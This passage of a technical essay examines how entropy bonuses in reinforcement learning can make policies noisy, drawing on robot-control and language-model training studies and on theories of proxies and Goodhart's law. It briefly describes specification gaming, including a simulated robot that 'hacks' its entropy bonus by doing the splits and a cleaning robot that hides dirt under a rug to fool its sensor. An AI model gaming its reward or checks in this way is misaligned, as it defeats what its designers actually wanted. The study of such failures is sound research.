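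SAC learned much more slowly than SACZero and finished with a lower score. When Yu and colleagues examined one of SAC's policies at 2 million steps, they found the robot sitting in the splits and making no progress. They write in a caption that it "hacks entropy bonuses by doing the splits to increase episode lengths". The robot doesn't fall in that position, so the episode continues and each step can add more entropy reward.

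The behaviour began right after 1 million steps, when most episodes started to last the full 1,600. At about 1.2 million steps, the entropy reward decayed because α had fallen. By 2 million steps this reward was very small, yet the robot was still doing the splits, and the policy took a long time to recover.

The robot therefore kept doing the splits after the entropy reward for them had nearly vanished. Late in the run, the current sum was almost entirely task reward, and a robot that does not move earns none of the 300 for distance, so its policy was not maximizing that sum. Yu and colleagues warn that a large entropy reward early in training can have irreversible effects. By the time α is small, the policy explores little and may have settled into a poor solution.

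Even at 1 million steps, the splits may not have been the best policy for the sum. A robot that shuffled forward at random for all 1,600 steps might have earned reward for both entropy and distance. Entropy was also not the only reason to stay still, since moving risks the penalty for a fall. SACLite and SACZero showed the same behaviour but quickly abandoned it, which suggests that the entropy reward prolonged a common early mistake.

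Longer episodes do not explain all the damage. On a harder course with obstacles, pits and stairs, SACLite did better than SACZero, even though SACZero removes the average bonus for staying in the episode.

Yu and colleagues found similar differences in tasks that never end early. They trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks, and SAC did much worse than SACLite at pushing a box and at picking one up and placing it. One explanation they considered is that the value estimates may have to keep adjusting because the average entropy reward changes during training. The other is that differences in entropy between situations may obscure the task reward.

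SACZero removes the moving average of the entropy bonus but keeps the differences from it. It matched SACLite at pushing, which suggests that the moving target hurt performance, but did worse at picking and placing, which suggests that the differences did too. A moving target is a problem with training, not with the sum. In a task without an ending, adding the same bonus to every step doesn't change the best policy, but learning can still suffer while the size of that bonus keeps changing.

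The harm appeared only on some tasks. On four walking and running tasks, the three algorithms performed about equally well. On eight tasks from the DeepMind control suite, SACLite was much better than SAC on three and almost the same on the other five.

### Entropy that rises without a bonus

A policy can also become noisier when its objective contains no entropy term. The usual updates for language models depend on an answer's advantage, which is how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same prompt. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives how these updates affect entropy. Reinforcing an answer that was already likely concentrates the policy, while reinforcing an unlikely one spreads it out. Negative advantages have the opposite effects, so penalizing a likely answer raises entropy by shifting probability to the alternatives.

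*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports repeated surges of entropy in language-model agents that did simulated household tasks, shopped on a simulated website or answered questions with a search tool. Entropy first fell as the agents learned the required format for their actions. Later it rose sharply, often while rewards stalled or fell, and the agents repeated sentences and invented product attributes. Entropy then subsided before rising again.

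Li and colleagues trace the surges to the network representing correct and incorrect attempts in nearly the same way. When it does, an update that makes an incorrect attempt less likely also makes correct ones less likely, and probability spreads to other outputs, including bad ones. The attempts then become more varied, so penalizing incorrect ones has less effect on correct ones. Training concentrates the policy again, and the cycle restarts.

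Their measurements fit this account. Just before a surge in the shopping task, the updates for penalized attempts overlapped most with those for the rest of the group, and this pattern largely disappeared afterwards. They also added a loss that helps the network tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. Entropy became steadier, and over three runs the average shopping success of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 67.1% to 77.0%, though that of Qwen2.5-7B barely changed.

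The objective in these experiments has no entropy term, and the reported settings include no entropy bonus. They do include a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. If the reference is more random than the current policy, that penalty can push entropy up towards the reference's level, so it may have contributed to the rise.

*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets that penalty to zero and lists no entropy bonus, yet its search agents also became incoherent. The paper defines collapse as a reward that comes within 2% of its peak and then stays below 80% of that peak for five steps. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 58 of 205 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at step 40.

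Entropy rose as the agents' text turned into a mix of letters and symbols. It then fell as the agents began to repeat a single word or character. The fall was a second stage of the breakdown, so a return to low entropy does not by itself show that a model has recovered.

Wu and colleagues found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones through almost the whole run. They suspect that training kept penalizing fluent answers for being wrong and reinforced fluent language too little to preserve it. Their full method reduces penalties on useful search steps, balances positive and negative advantages at the final answer, and stops training on a tag that every answer shares. None of the three models they tested collapsed under this method. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the balancing step to the other two changes reduced the share of incoherent outputs from 6.7% to zero. In a separate test on a 3B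 model, weakening the positive advantages again led to collapse. These interventions are better evidence for the role of negative advantages than the training curves alone.

Verma's agent, whose failure prompted the comparison with gaming, also used search, so it might have become noisy even without the bonus. A matching run with α = 0 would show how much of the noise depends on the bonus.

Clipping can also affect whether entropy rises or falls. It limits how far training can move a token's probability, often to within about 20% of its previous value. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that depended on a coin flip instead of the answer. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. The objective had no entropy term and no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

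Every answer had the same expected reward in this experiment, so every policy was equally good under the stated objective. Maximizing that objective cannot explain either trend.

Chen and colleagues also derive when entropy should rise without clipping. In a choice between two actions, small random updates lower entropy on average if the likelier action has a probability below 0.824, and raise it if the probability is higher. A policy that is already very confident can therefore become more random when rewards carry no information. However, accuracy often improved in their unclipped runs, so the extra entropy did not always harm task performance.

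*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the effects of the two clipping limits. The limit on how far a probability can fall raises entropy, while the limit on how far it can rise lowers entropy. Experiments averaged over three seeds show these effects with both random and true rewards.

Even rounding can make entropy fall when it would otherwise rise. Petrenko and colleagues studied DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise by up to 28% but fall by at most 20%. These limits favour higher entropy. But training software often uses a 16-bit number format, BF16, whose rounding makes the ratio of new to old probability look too large on average. As a result, increases reach their limit too early and decreases reach theirs too late, which lowers entropy.

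The researchers switched to FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, and stopped rounding the probabilities before calculating the ratio. They tested the change on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use tools. With Qwen-3-8B, DAPO's entropy had collapsed before the change but rose rapidly after it. With the larger Qwen-3-32B, entropy sometimes grew out of control. DAPO had no entropy bonus in these experiments, and the change in number format did not alter its stated objective.

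### When the premise holds

For a particular run, one can test the premise by calculating R + αH for the noisy policy and for an earlier checkpoint, using the same α and measuring entropy as the objective does. If the noisy policy scores lower, training did not improve the sum between the two. If it scores higher, a second run with α = 0 can show whether the entropy bonus was responsible for the change.

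The premise that training maximizes the stated sum holds for the chain with a fixed entropy reward, where never finishing scores higher than finishing and removing the entropy reward removes the behaviour. It holds only roughly when α changes during training, because the policy may lag behind the changing sum. It also holds only roughly for an entropy cost, which balances reward against entropy at each step but ignores later entropy. An entropy cost therefore has to be judged by the update the code performs, not by a sum over the whole episode, although the two are identical in a one-step task.

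An entropy bonus can make a policy noisier even when the noisier policy scores lower on the stated sum of reward and bonus. Jiang and colleagues report a run that failed with an entropy weight of 0.005. If the objective averaged the entropy over tokens but not the reward, a policy that earned no reward could score at most about 0.06 in that run. A starting model that solved more than 6% of the problems would already have scored higher. The bonus caused the failure and a lower weight prevented it, even though the run moved away from the maximum of the stated sum.

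In such a run, training did not maximize the objective, so the argument from faithful optimization fails. Specification gaming does not fit either, since it requires behaviour that satisfies the stated objective. The same is true of the robot that was still doing the splits after its bonus had almost vanished. When there was no bonus, there was no entropy term to game or misweight. The fault then lies in the training method, and the remedy may be to rebalance the advantages, change the clipping limits or calculate probabilities more precisely.

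## When a weighted term counts as a proxy

The gaming argument holds only if entropy was a proxy, and the faithful-optimization argument holds only if the objective contained the right terms. Whether these conditions conflict depends on what counts as a proxy and what the designer wanted from the randomness.

### Kinds of proxy

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, contrasts a true utility function, which covers everything that matters, with a proxy that someone maximizes because the true function is too hard to measure or write down. The two can differ in several ways:

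- A subset proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. A department that counts its publications may ignore how original they are.
- A proxy can include every feature but combine them in a simpler form. In Neth's example, true utility is a weighted sum of two features, and someone who doesn't know the weights maximizes the unweighted sum.
- A correlated proxy is a different feature altogether, which someone pursues in the belief that it goes along with the one they care about.

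If a designer uses entropy to get exploration, entropy is a correlated proxy. If the designer wants both reward and entropy but gives entropy the wrong weight, the whole sum is a proxy for a better-weighted sum. Under this classification, someone who blames misweighting denies only that entropy was a stand-in for exploration, not that training optimized a proxy.

In Neth's main example of a subset proxy, two features, x and y, compete for limited resources, so that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20 and neither feature can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, which reaches its maximum of 6.64 when both features are 3.32. Maximizing x alone gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, so someone who started with both features at 3 would lower true utility from 6 to 4.25. Neth draws on a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which shows that under such conditions, maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits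 to its lowest possible value.

Wrong weights do less damage in the same setting. If true utility were x + 3y, maximizing x + y would still set both features to 3.32, giving a true utility of 13.29, close to the best possible value of 14.04. Each further increase in one feature requires a larger reduction in the other, so a moderate error in a weight moves the mixture only moderately away from the best one.

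With a language model's vocabulary, reward and entropy trade off at an almost constant rate. In the earlier example with the Qwen vocabulary and one good token, a policy that picks that token with probability P has an entropy of at most 11.93 × (1 − P), plus a term that never exceeds 0.69. Moving a percentage point of probability away from the good token lowers the reward by 0.01 and usually adds about 0.12 of entropy. The best policy therefore changes abruptly near the tipping point, where misweighting can do almost as much harm as leaving out the task reward.

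Neth notes that the theorem also covers correlated proxies, since it doesn't require the features in the proxy to have any true value. The theorem does assume that every feature uses up resources that could go to another. If entropy and exploration competed in this way, the theorem would seem to predict that training drives exploration to its minimum. But they need not compete, because a random action can also be informative.

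### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell et al., 2024) proposes a common mechanism for proxy failures in government, biology, economics and AI. It opens with an example from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid residents for dead rats and later for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear in the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty.

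John and colleagues use "regulator" for whatever pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents. Here the officials were the regulator, their goal was fewer rats, the residents were the agents, and the number of tails was the proxy. An agent need not be a person or active in any sense. In one of their AI examples, the agents are potential strategies and the regulator is the AI architecture. In another example, exploration in the brain, the goal is knowledge and the proxy is a reward signal for novelty.

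John and colleagues define a proxy as the property on which the regulator bases its feedback, and they allow it to combine several measures into one number. For an entropy bonus, the regulator could be the training process, and the agents could be the candidate policies it selects among. Training bases its feedback on R + αH, so the whole sum fits their definition better than entropy does as a proxy for exploration.

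The goal is harder to identify. The training process optimizes only the sum, whereas the designer may want exploration, a good final policy or something else. Replying to commentators, John and colleagues write that proxy failure is always relative to the chosen regulator, goal and agent, and that one can always find a goal for which nothing failed. One commentator had pointed out that addiction is a success from the perspective of the brain's dopamine system. Similarly, an almost random policy can be a success if the goal is to maximize the stated sum, even though it fails at the task.

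John and colleagues expect pressure towards proxy failure under two conditions: the regulator's feedback depends on the proxy, and some ways of raising the proxy do not serve the goal. An entropy bonus meets both conditions, since meaningless tokens can raise entropy just as promising ones can.

Their reply also separates open proxy failure, where the proxy was poor for reasons unrelated to optimizing it, from closed failure, where optimization made it worse. Only closed failure fits Goodhart's law. The failure of the entropy bonus was closed if a little randomness helped the model find better answers until training pushed entropy too high, and open if random tokens never helped.

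One of the 20 commentaries published with the article compares proxies with heuristics, which replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, people may judge how common an event is by how easily instances come to mind. According to the commentary, such a shortcut can mislead but does not usually get worse with use, whereas a proxy can because agents respond to feedback based on it. John and colleagues are reluctant to count heuristics as proxies. They think feedback can amplify a proxy because a proxy is a single number, while a heuristic is a rule.

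Reinforcement learning encourages exploration both with fixed heuristics and with weighted terms in the objective. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trains a simulated cleaning robot that sometimes takes random actions. A fixed schedule lowers the probability of a random action from 100% to 5% over the first 300 episodes, and training cannot raise that probability, however useless the random actions are. With an entropy bonus, training can increase randomness because the objective rewards it.

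### Four designers with the same formula

Four designers could write R + αH for different reasons, and the same noisy policy could be a failure for one and acceptable to another.

The first designer wants exploration during training and will deploy the most likely action in each state. Entropy is only a means for this designer, and a large amount of it is harmless. In a single choice, the policy that maximizes the sum of reward and weighted entropy ranks the actions by their rewards at any positive α. Even when this policy picks the one good token in the Qwen vocabulary only about one time in eight, no other token is nearly as likely, so a system that always takes the most likely token would never make a mistake.

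This safeguard can fail in longer tasks. In the 1,000-token example at α = 0.001, the correct first token is more likely than a wrong one, but the difference is far too small for training to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' two-step control task, entropy changed the ranking of actions, and the learned policy's most likely first action led to the bad state.

The second designer wants an easier optimization problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) studied an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated the exact gradient of the objective, so the agent did not have to discover anything by trial and error. Even so, about 25% of random starting points led to a policy that earned less than the best reward. When they added an entropy bonus and reduced it during training,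 none of them did.

The calculation already used complete information about the grid, so the bonus could not have helped by revealing more. Ahmed and colleagues found that the plain objective was almost flat around the policy that went to the smaller reward. None of the small parameter changes they sampled improved the objective there, but many did once the bonus was added. A more random policy also smoothed the path between the two solutions, which had been separated by a valley of poor policies.

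They then trained simulated robots while setting the amount of randomness directly. On Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate rose with the randomness, and the more random policies led to final rewards two to eight times as high as the least random ones did. On the third task, HalfCheetah, final rewards were similar at every level. They used five random seeds and caution that fine comparisons are unreliable, but the differences between tasks suggest that smoothing is not a general effect of entropy.

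*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) describes a theoretical result by Mei and colleagues with a similar implication. Adding an entropy bonus to a policy gradient method makes its remaining error shrink exponentially with the number of steps t, rather than in proportion to 1/t. But the faster method approaches the policy that is best for the sum of reward and bonus, so a designer who cares only about reward is again using entropy as a means and must still remove the bonus at some point.

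The third designer wants a policy that still works when conditions change. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained on reward alone always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the one trained on reward plus entropy used many routes and often got around it.

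They also prove a link between entropy and a worst case. Suppose that an adversary may replace the reward function with any other from a certain set. At α = 1, the replacement that is worst for a given policy pays r(a) − ln p(a) for action a, which adds least to the actions that the policy takes most often. The policy's expected reward is then

Σ p(a) [r(a) − ln p(a)] = R + H,

which is exactly the stated objective. In one of their examples, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy for the sum picks them with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, and the worst replacement then pays 2.313 for either action. A policy that always picks the first action can only count on 2. A designer who faces this adversary wants the sum itself, so the sum is not a proxy.

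The link is less direct for changes in how the environment responds to actions. Eysenbach and Levine show that one must first transform the task reward into a more pessimistic one. The sum of this new reward and the entropy term then gives a lower bound on the worst-case reward across a set of altered environments, which grows with the policy's entropy. The sum is a proxy for worst-case reward, but raising it also raises the minimum reward that the designer can expect.

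Entropy remains a means to robustness, but the deployed policy has to stay random, because a robot that always took its most likely route could not get around a new obstacle by chance. Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only at relatively large entropy weights. All of their policies did well without a disturbance, but when they shifted the puck mid-episode, only the policy with the largest weight coped with the larger shifts. The right weight may therefore be larger for this designer than for the first.

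The fourth designer wants unpredictability. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that a player chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each can always play paper. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the player then averages −0.25 per game. No opponent can exploit a player who chooses all three moves equally often. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) similarly shows that an aversion to deterministic policies protects against an adversary who changes the rewards.

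Entropy is the average of −ln p(a), which measures how surprising each action is to someone who knows the policy. A designer might want surprise for its own sake, but for one who wants to avoid losing, entropy is only a means, and more of it can be worse. Suppose that in rock paper scissors, rock beating scissors pays 2 instead of 1. The safe policy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The uniform policy has more entropy, 1.099 instead of 1.040, but loses an average of a third of a point per game to an opponent who always plays rock.

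### Exploration belongs to a course of learning

For the first designer, entropy could arguably never have been more than a stand-in for exploration. Whether an action counts as exploration depends on what the learner has already tried and on whether training will use the result, while entropy depends only on the current policy's probabilities. The same policy can therefore explore at one time and not at another, so exploration cannot be a function of the policy alone.

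A policy that chooses among four actions with equal probability has an entropy of 1.386 nats. At the start of training, when all the rewards are unknown, its choices are informative. Once the learner knows every reward for certain, the policy has the same entropy but no longer explores. It also doesn't explore if the designer has frozen its parameters and deployed it.

Exploration can also happen without entropy. A learner could try actions A, B, C and D in turn, using a completely predictable policy at each step. It would have tried every action after four steps. Choosing at random with equal probabilities takes more than eight steps on average to try all four.

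A policy may take the learner's history into account, for instance by counting how often it has tried each action, and its behaviour could then change as actions became familiar. A bonus for rarely tried actions would be closer to exploration than entropy is. This supports the argument, because such a bonus needs the history. The argument doesn't show that entropy is a bad proxy, since a function of the policy may still track exploration well over much of training.

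Exploration is also a vague goal. It could mean visiting new states, not settling too soon on one action or producing a variety of answers, and a policy can do one of these without the others. Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals’ perverse effects on proxies*, argues that a proxy is usually an impossible translation of an abstract goal with many meanings into a single measure, and so should not be called a success or a failure. John and colleagues reply that this goes too far, since a proxy can still approximate an ideal that nobody can fully reach. A designer can avoid part of the problem by saying what the exploration is for, as Mnih and colleagues did when they described the bonus as a way to discourage premature convergence.

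Defenders of faithful optimization can also reply that a designer may adopt the sum itself as the aim. Haarnoja and colleagues come close to this when they make random behaviour part of what they want. John and colleagues accept that a proxy can become a goal, as money does for people who first wanted it only for what it could buy. If a designer has adopted R + αH as the aim, it isn't a proxy for anything else, and the argument about exploration no longer applies.

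At α = 5 in the original four-action task, the policy that maximises the sum earns a task reward of only 0.289 out of a possible 1. A designer whose final aim was this sum would have no reason to object to that result or to lower the weight. Anyone who does lower it after seeing the result must have been judging the policy by another standard, which might be task performance alone or a sum with a smaller weight, in which entropy is still an end. Lowering the weight therefore shows that the original sum was not the final aim, but it does not show that entropy was a proxy for exploration.

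Writing down the sum doesn't show that the designer wanted it. In economics, Becker and Murphy argued that an addict's drug use reflects the addict's preferences by definition, and John and colleagues point out that this rules out failure by assumption. Similarly, if the formula defines the designer's aim, no stated objective could be wrong, even a misweighted one.

### Signs that entropy was only a means

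Designers rarely say whether they value entropy for itself, but how they treat it gives some evidence. They may reduce its weight to zero during training or switch off the policy's randomness at deployment. Another test is whether they would welcome more entropy once the system has learned the task. The table lists the expected answers for the four designers.

| What the designer wants | Reduce α to zero during training? | Switch off randomness at deployment? | Welcome more entropy after learning? |
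|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Easier optimization | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robustness | No | No | Only if the protection is worth the lost reward |
| Unpredictability | No | No | Yes, unless it leads to worse moves |

Ahmed and colleagues treated entropy as a means to an end. In the grid experiment, they reduced its weight during training, and they call the objective with zero entropy weight the "true objective". They tested their simulated robots with the randomness switched off because, they explain, they relied on it only for exploration.

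The work of Haarnoja and colleagues is a mixed case, because they made randomness part of their aim but removed it for evaluation. The standard benchmark score counts only task reward, so this choice may reflect what the benchmark measures more than what they value.

The absence of a sign is weaker evidence than its presence. A designer might leave α at 0.0001 throughout training because a bonus that small does no noticeable harm. A chatbot developer might keep some randomness at deployment so that repeated requests get different answers, even if the bonus in training was only for exploration.

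The reason for adding the term is often better evidence of whether it is a proxy. Verma and the Skywork developers both turned to an entropy bonus because training had gone wrong, so entropy was probably a means to another end. That supports the gaming argument's first premise in those cases, although keeping a policy from collapsing is a narrower goal than exploration.

### A target instead of a weight

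A designer can also state how much entropy the policy should have and let the algorithm find the weight, as in the versions of soft actor-critic with an adjustable α. The problem is then to

maximize R subject to H ≥ H₀,

where H₀ is the target entropy. To solve it, the algorithm trains the policy on R + α(H − H₀) and adjusts α as it goes, never letting it fall below zero. At any moment the best policy is the same as for R + αH, because αH₀ does not depend on the policy.

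In this form, α is the rate at which the policy must give up reward to gain entropy. Suppose the entropy target in the four-action task is 0.940. The best policy then picks the good action with probability 0.70 and each of the others with probability 0.10. The good action is seven times as likely as any other, so e^(1/α) = 7 and α = 0.514. Raising the target by 0.01 would therefore lower the expected reward by about 0.005.

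If every reward were ten times larger, α would settle at 5.14 and the best policy would stay the same. The designer therefore no longer has to match the weight to the reward scale, which Haarnoja and colleagues had to tune for each task.

A fixed weight also implies a level of entropy, even if the designer never considers it. In this task, α = 1 gives the same best policy as an entropy target of 1.27, about 92% of the maximum. A designer who found α = 1 natural might have rejected that target immediately.

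The entropy target can also be wrong. With four actions, a target of half the maximum entropy lets the best policy pick the good action 81% of the time. With the Qwen vocabulary, the same fraction lowers this to 56%, because so many worthless tokens are available. It makes little sense to blame α for this drop, since the algorithm has correctly set α to meet a bad target.

The constraint also shows that the designer wants at least a certain amount of entropy and assigns no value to more, whereas a fixed bonus keeps rewarding entropy up to the maximum. But it does not explain why the designer wants that amount. Eysenbach and Levine offer a reason for a designer who wants robustness, because a minimum entropy implies a minimum size for the set of disturbances that the policy can withstand. A designer who wants exploration needs another reason for choosing that amount.

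### Reward shaping as a comparison

Adding a term to help training need not change what the best policy is. Reward shaping adds extra rewards that guide a learner towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. In the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ assigns a number, the potential, to each state and γ is the discount factor. Osei's cleaning robot has to pick up dirt and carry it to a bin. Its potential is higher the closer it is to its current objective, so it receives extra reward for approaching.

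Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over an episode of T steps, their discounted sum is

γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s_0).

The policy doesn't affect the starting state s_0. The other term is zero if the potential of the final state is zero, and it approaches zero in a task that never ends. Without discounting, a robot that walks in a circle gains nothing from shaping, because it returns to the potential it started from.

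Entropy bonuses do not cancel in this way. If the robot walks in the same circle with a random policy, it receives αH at every step of every lap, so the bonus can change which policy is best.

Distance to the dirt is also a proxy, since it stands in for progress in cleaning. It is harmless to the best policy because of how it enters the reward, so we can't conclude that maximizing a term will do damage just because the term is a proxy. But shaping cannot repair a bad task reward. Osei's robot was rewarded according to a sensor's count of cells without visible dirt, and it could cover dirt with a rug. After training, it covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin.

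An entropy bonus is a similarly neutral aid only if the designer reduces α to zero before training ends. That restores the original objective, but training may not recover a good policy. Yu and colleagues' walking robot, for example, kept doing the splits after its bonus had almost vanished.

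## Whether entropy tracks exploration, and whether a better weight cures inflation

Setting the entropy weight to zero always removes whatever inflation the bonus caused, so removing inflation isn't enough to support the misweighting account. A useful test is whether some positive weight, or schedule of weights, produces a policy that does the task well and has also explored more than it would have without the bonus. If entropy is a poor measure of exploration, no weight will do this, and the designer has to reward something else.

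The test works only with a limit on what counts as a weight. A designer who could weight every question and token separately could turn the bonus into almost anything, including one that ignores most of the vocabulary. Here, a change of weight is a change to the single number α, possibly during training, and any change to what α multiplies is a change of measure.

The test also needs a measure of exploration other than entropy. For reasoning models, the usual choice is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers measure it after training, so it reflects exploration during training only indirectly. But a model that merely became noisier would score worse on it, because meaningless strings are almost never correct.

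### Entropy and the variety of answers

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compares entropy with the variety of a model's answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with entropy weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where a negative weight penalizes entropy. During training they measured n-gram diversity, which is high when answers rarely repeat the same short sequences of words. Its rank correlation with entropy averaged 0.88, where 1 means the two always rose and fell together. The correlation was 0.79 for a second measure, based on how much each answer overlaps with the others.

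Both measure wording. A model that wrote random tokens would hardly ever repeat a sequence, so it would look extremely diverse. The correlations show that entropy tracks variety, including useless variety.

Pass@k gives a better indication. The paper lists the entropy and test scores of 19 models trained in different ways, most of them without an entropy bonus. The rank correlations calculated from these figures are about 0.72 between entropy and pass@64 on five sets of mathematics problems, and about −0.06 between entropy and average accuracy. Models with more entropy were more likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts, but no more likely to solve it on a given attempt.

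The correlation weakens towards the top of the entropy range. The model with the highest entropy, 0.88, had a pass@64 of 73.5%, while one with an entropy of 0.21 reached 75.8%. All 19 models were far below the maximum entropy of about 11.9, which a uniform policy would have. A uniform policy's pass@64 would be practically zero, so the correlation has to reverse somewhere in between.

The relationship between entropy and accuracy also depends on the task. In models trained only on mathematics, average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell as entropy rose during training, with a correlation of −0.89. On a test of following instructions, the correlation was 0.63.

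### Different words, same answer

New ideas and new phrasings can both raise token entropy, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) also use semantic entropy, which doesn't depend on phrasing, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*. They sample several responses to a question, group those with the same final answer, add up the probabilities in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

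Suppose a model gives eight equally likely responses. If all eight conclude that the answer is 12, the semantic entropy is zero, even if their wording differs. If four conclude 12, two conclude 15 and two conclude 20, the semantic entropy is 1.04 nats.

Semantic entropy can also mismeasure exploration. Two different proofs of the same result count as one answer. Eight different random guesses at a number count as eight answers and give the highest possible value for eight samples, ln 8, or about 2.08. A bonus for semantic entropy could therefore reward guessing.

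Cao and colleagues avoid that problem by leaving the entropy of the model's answers out of the objective. They use it before training to sort questions from easy to hard, assuming that answers vary more when a question is difficult. During training, they limit changes to low-entropy tokens instead of rewarding entropy at every token. In their comparison, entropy exploded under GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus.

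### What flattening a distribution can reach

A language model may be able to approach a problem in several ways but use one of them almost every time. *EEPO* (2025) argues that an entropy bonus does little to change this. The bonus flattens the distribution, but the same approach remains the most likely, so the model keeps sampling it and training keeps reinforcing it.

The premise is right, but it doesn't quite establish the conclusion. Suppose a model uses three approaches with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Taking the square root of each and rescaling flattens the distribution to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The order is unchanged, but the chance that eight samples include the rarest approach rises from 8% to 46%. Flattening can therefore reveal rare approaches if they gain the probability, but in a language model much of it may go to tokens that belong to no sensible approach.

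*EEPO* instead changes how answers are sampled. For each question, the model produces half of its answers, and then a copy of the model takes one training step that makes those answers less likely and produces the other half. *EEPO* then discards the copy and trains the main model on both halves in the ordinary way. The extra step occurs only when recent entropy is below 0.3, so entropy is used as a warning signal, and the model isn't rewarded for raising it.

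The researchers compared this method with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO at the best of several larger entropy weights. The larger weight raised average scores by 2.9 percentage points on Qwen2.5-3B, 2.0 on Llama 3.2 3B and 1.2 on Qwen3-8B. Their method raised them by 5.1, 5.8 and 3.6 points. A better weight therefore helped on every model, but only a third to three fifths as much as their method.

The size of the difference is uncertain. On Qwen2.5-3B, the larger entropy weight did better on the two biggest benchmarks, at 25.0% against 23.5% and 29.6% against 29.3%. The other method had the higher average because every benchmark counted equally and it solved about three more of the 40 problems in the AMC 2023 competition set and one more of the 30 in AIME 2024.

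### Verma's search agent

Verma concludes from five versions of a search agent that an entropy bonus applied equally to all tokens has "no stable setting". In the first version, which had no bonus, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. The second and third versions added a bonus, but entropy still collapsed when the weight was low, and the agent's text became noise when it was high.

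Verma explains that the pressure towards collapse changes during training while the weight stays fixed, so a weight that balances this pressure at step 50 could be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400. This is a reason to doubt constant weights, though two versions are too few to rule them all out. The argument doesn't apply to a weight that changes with the pressure, which none of the five versions had.

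The fourth version let rare tokens gain probability faster, which only delayed the collapse. The fifth kept that change and added Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues, with the entropy weight at zero. Clip-Cov excludes from the update tokens where training strongly reinforces a choice that was already likely. To find them, it multiplies how far each token's probability is above average by how far its advantage is above average, then picks the tokens with the largest products. Verma excluded two tokens in every 10,000.

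Entropy now swung by smaller and smaller amounts, settled near 0.73, and then drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750. Even 0.64 is more than three times the first version's starting entropy, so the "healthy" range was not simply the starting level.

It is hard to say whether the steadier entropy led to better exploration. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of factual questions and by 5.6 on another. But each test had only about 36 questions, so the model gained only about three correct answers on the first and two on the second. When Verma tested the step-750 model on 500 questions from each set, it scored 7 to 11 points lower than on the small tests. Two of the larger evaluations also produced different overall averages for the fifth version, 30.8% and 23.1%, although it ranked best among the versions in both.

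Verma also ran the agent without Clip-Cov and found that entropy didn't collapse, but accuracy fluctuated. The book's lesson is that "entropy alone is insufficient". This counts against entropy as a measure of exploration. The fifth version succeeded with an objective that didn't reward entropy. Its success shows only that a designer can prevent collapse without a bonus, which is compatible with either account of why the bonus failed.

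### A weight that follows the entropy

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, make the strongest case for adjusting the weight. They first trained Qwen3-4B with fixed weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 and found that no single weight was best for both hard competition problems and easy school problems. A larger weight improved accuracy on the hard problems, up to a point, but reduced it on the easy ones. At 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both and the answers became much longer.

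Their method adjusts the entropy weight to keep entropy near a target, as versions of soft actor-critic with an adjustable α do. The target is 40% of the model's entropy at the start of training. The researchers chose a relative target because starting entropy ranged from about 0.07 to 1.44 across setups.

The method also gives each question its own share of the bonus. If g is the fraction of sampled answers that were correct, the question's weight is

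α · max(0, ρ − g)/ρ,

where ρ is a cutoff that they set to 0.2. A question that the model never answers correctly gets the full weight α. One that it solves once in 16 attempts gets about 69% of it, and one that it solves at least a fifth of the time gets no bonus.

The table shows how much each part contributed on Qwen3-8B. The first column of results is accuracy on AIME 2024, and the second is the average over four benchmarks.

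| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.5 | 46.0 |
| Tuned fixed weight | 23.4 | 48.8 |
| Weight adjusted to an entropy target | 29.4 | 53.5 |
| Weight dependent on difficulty | 28.9 | 53.7 |
| Both | 31.4 | 55.4 |

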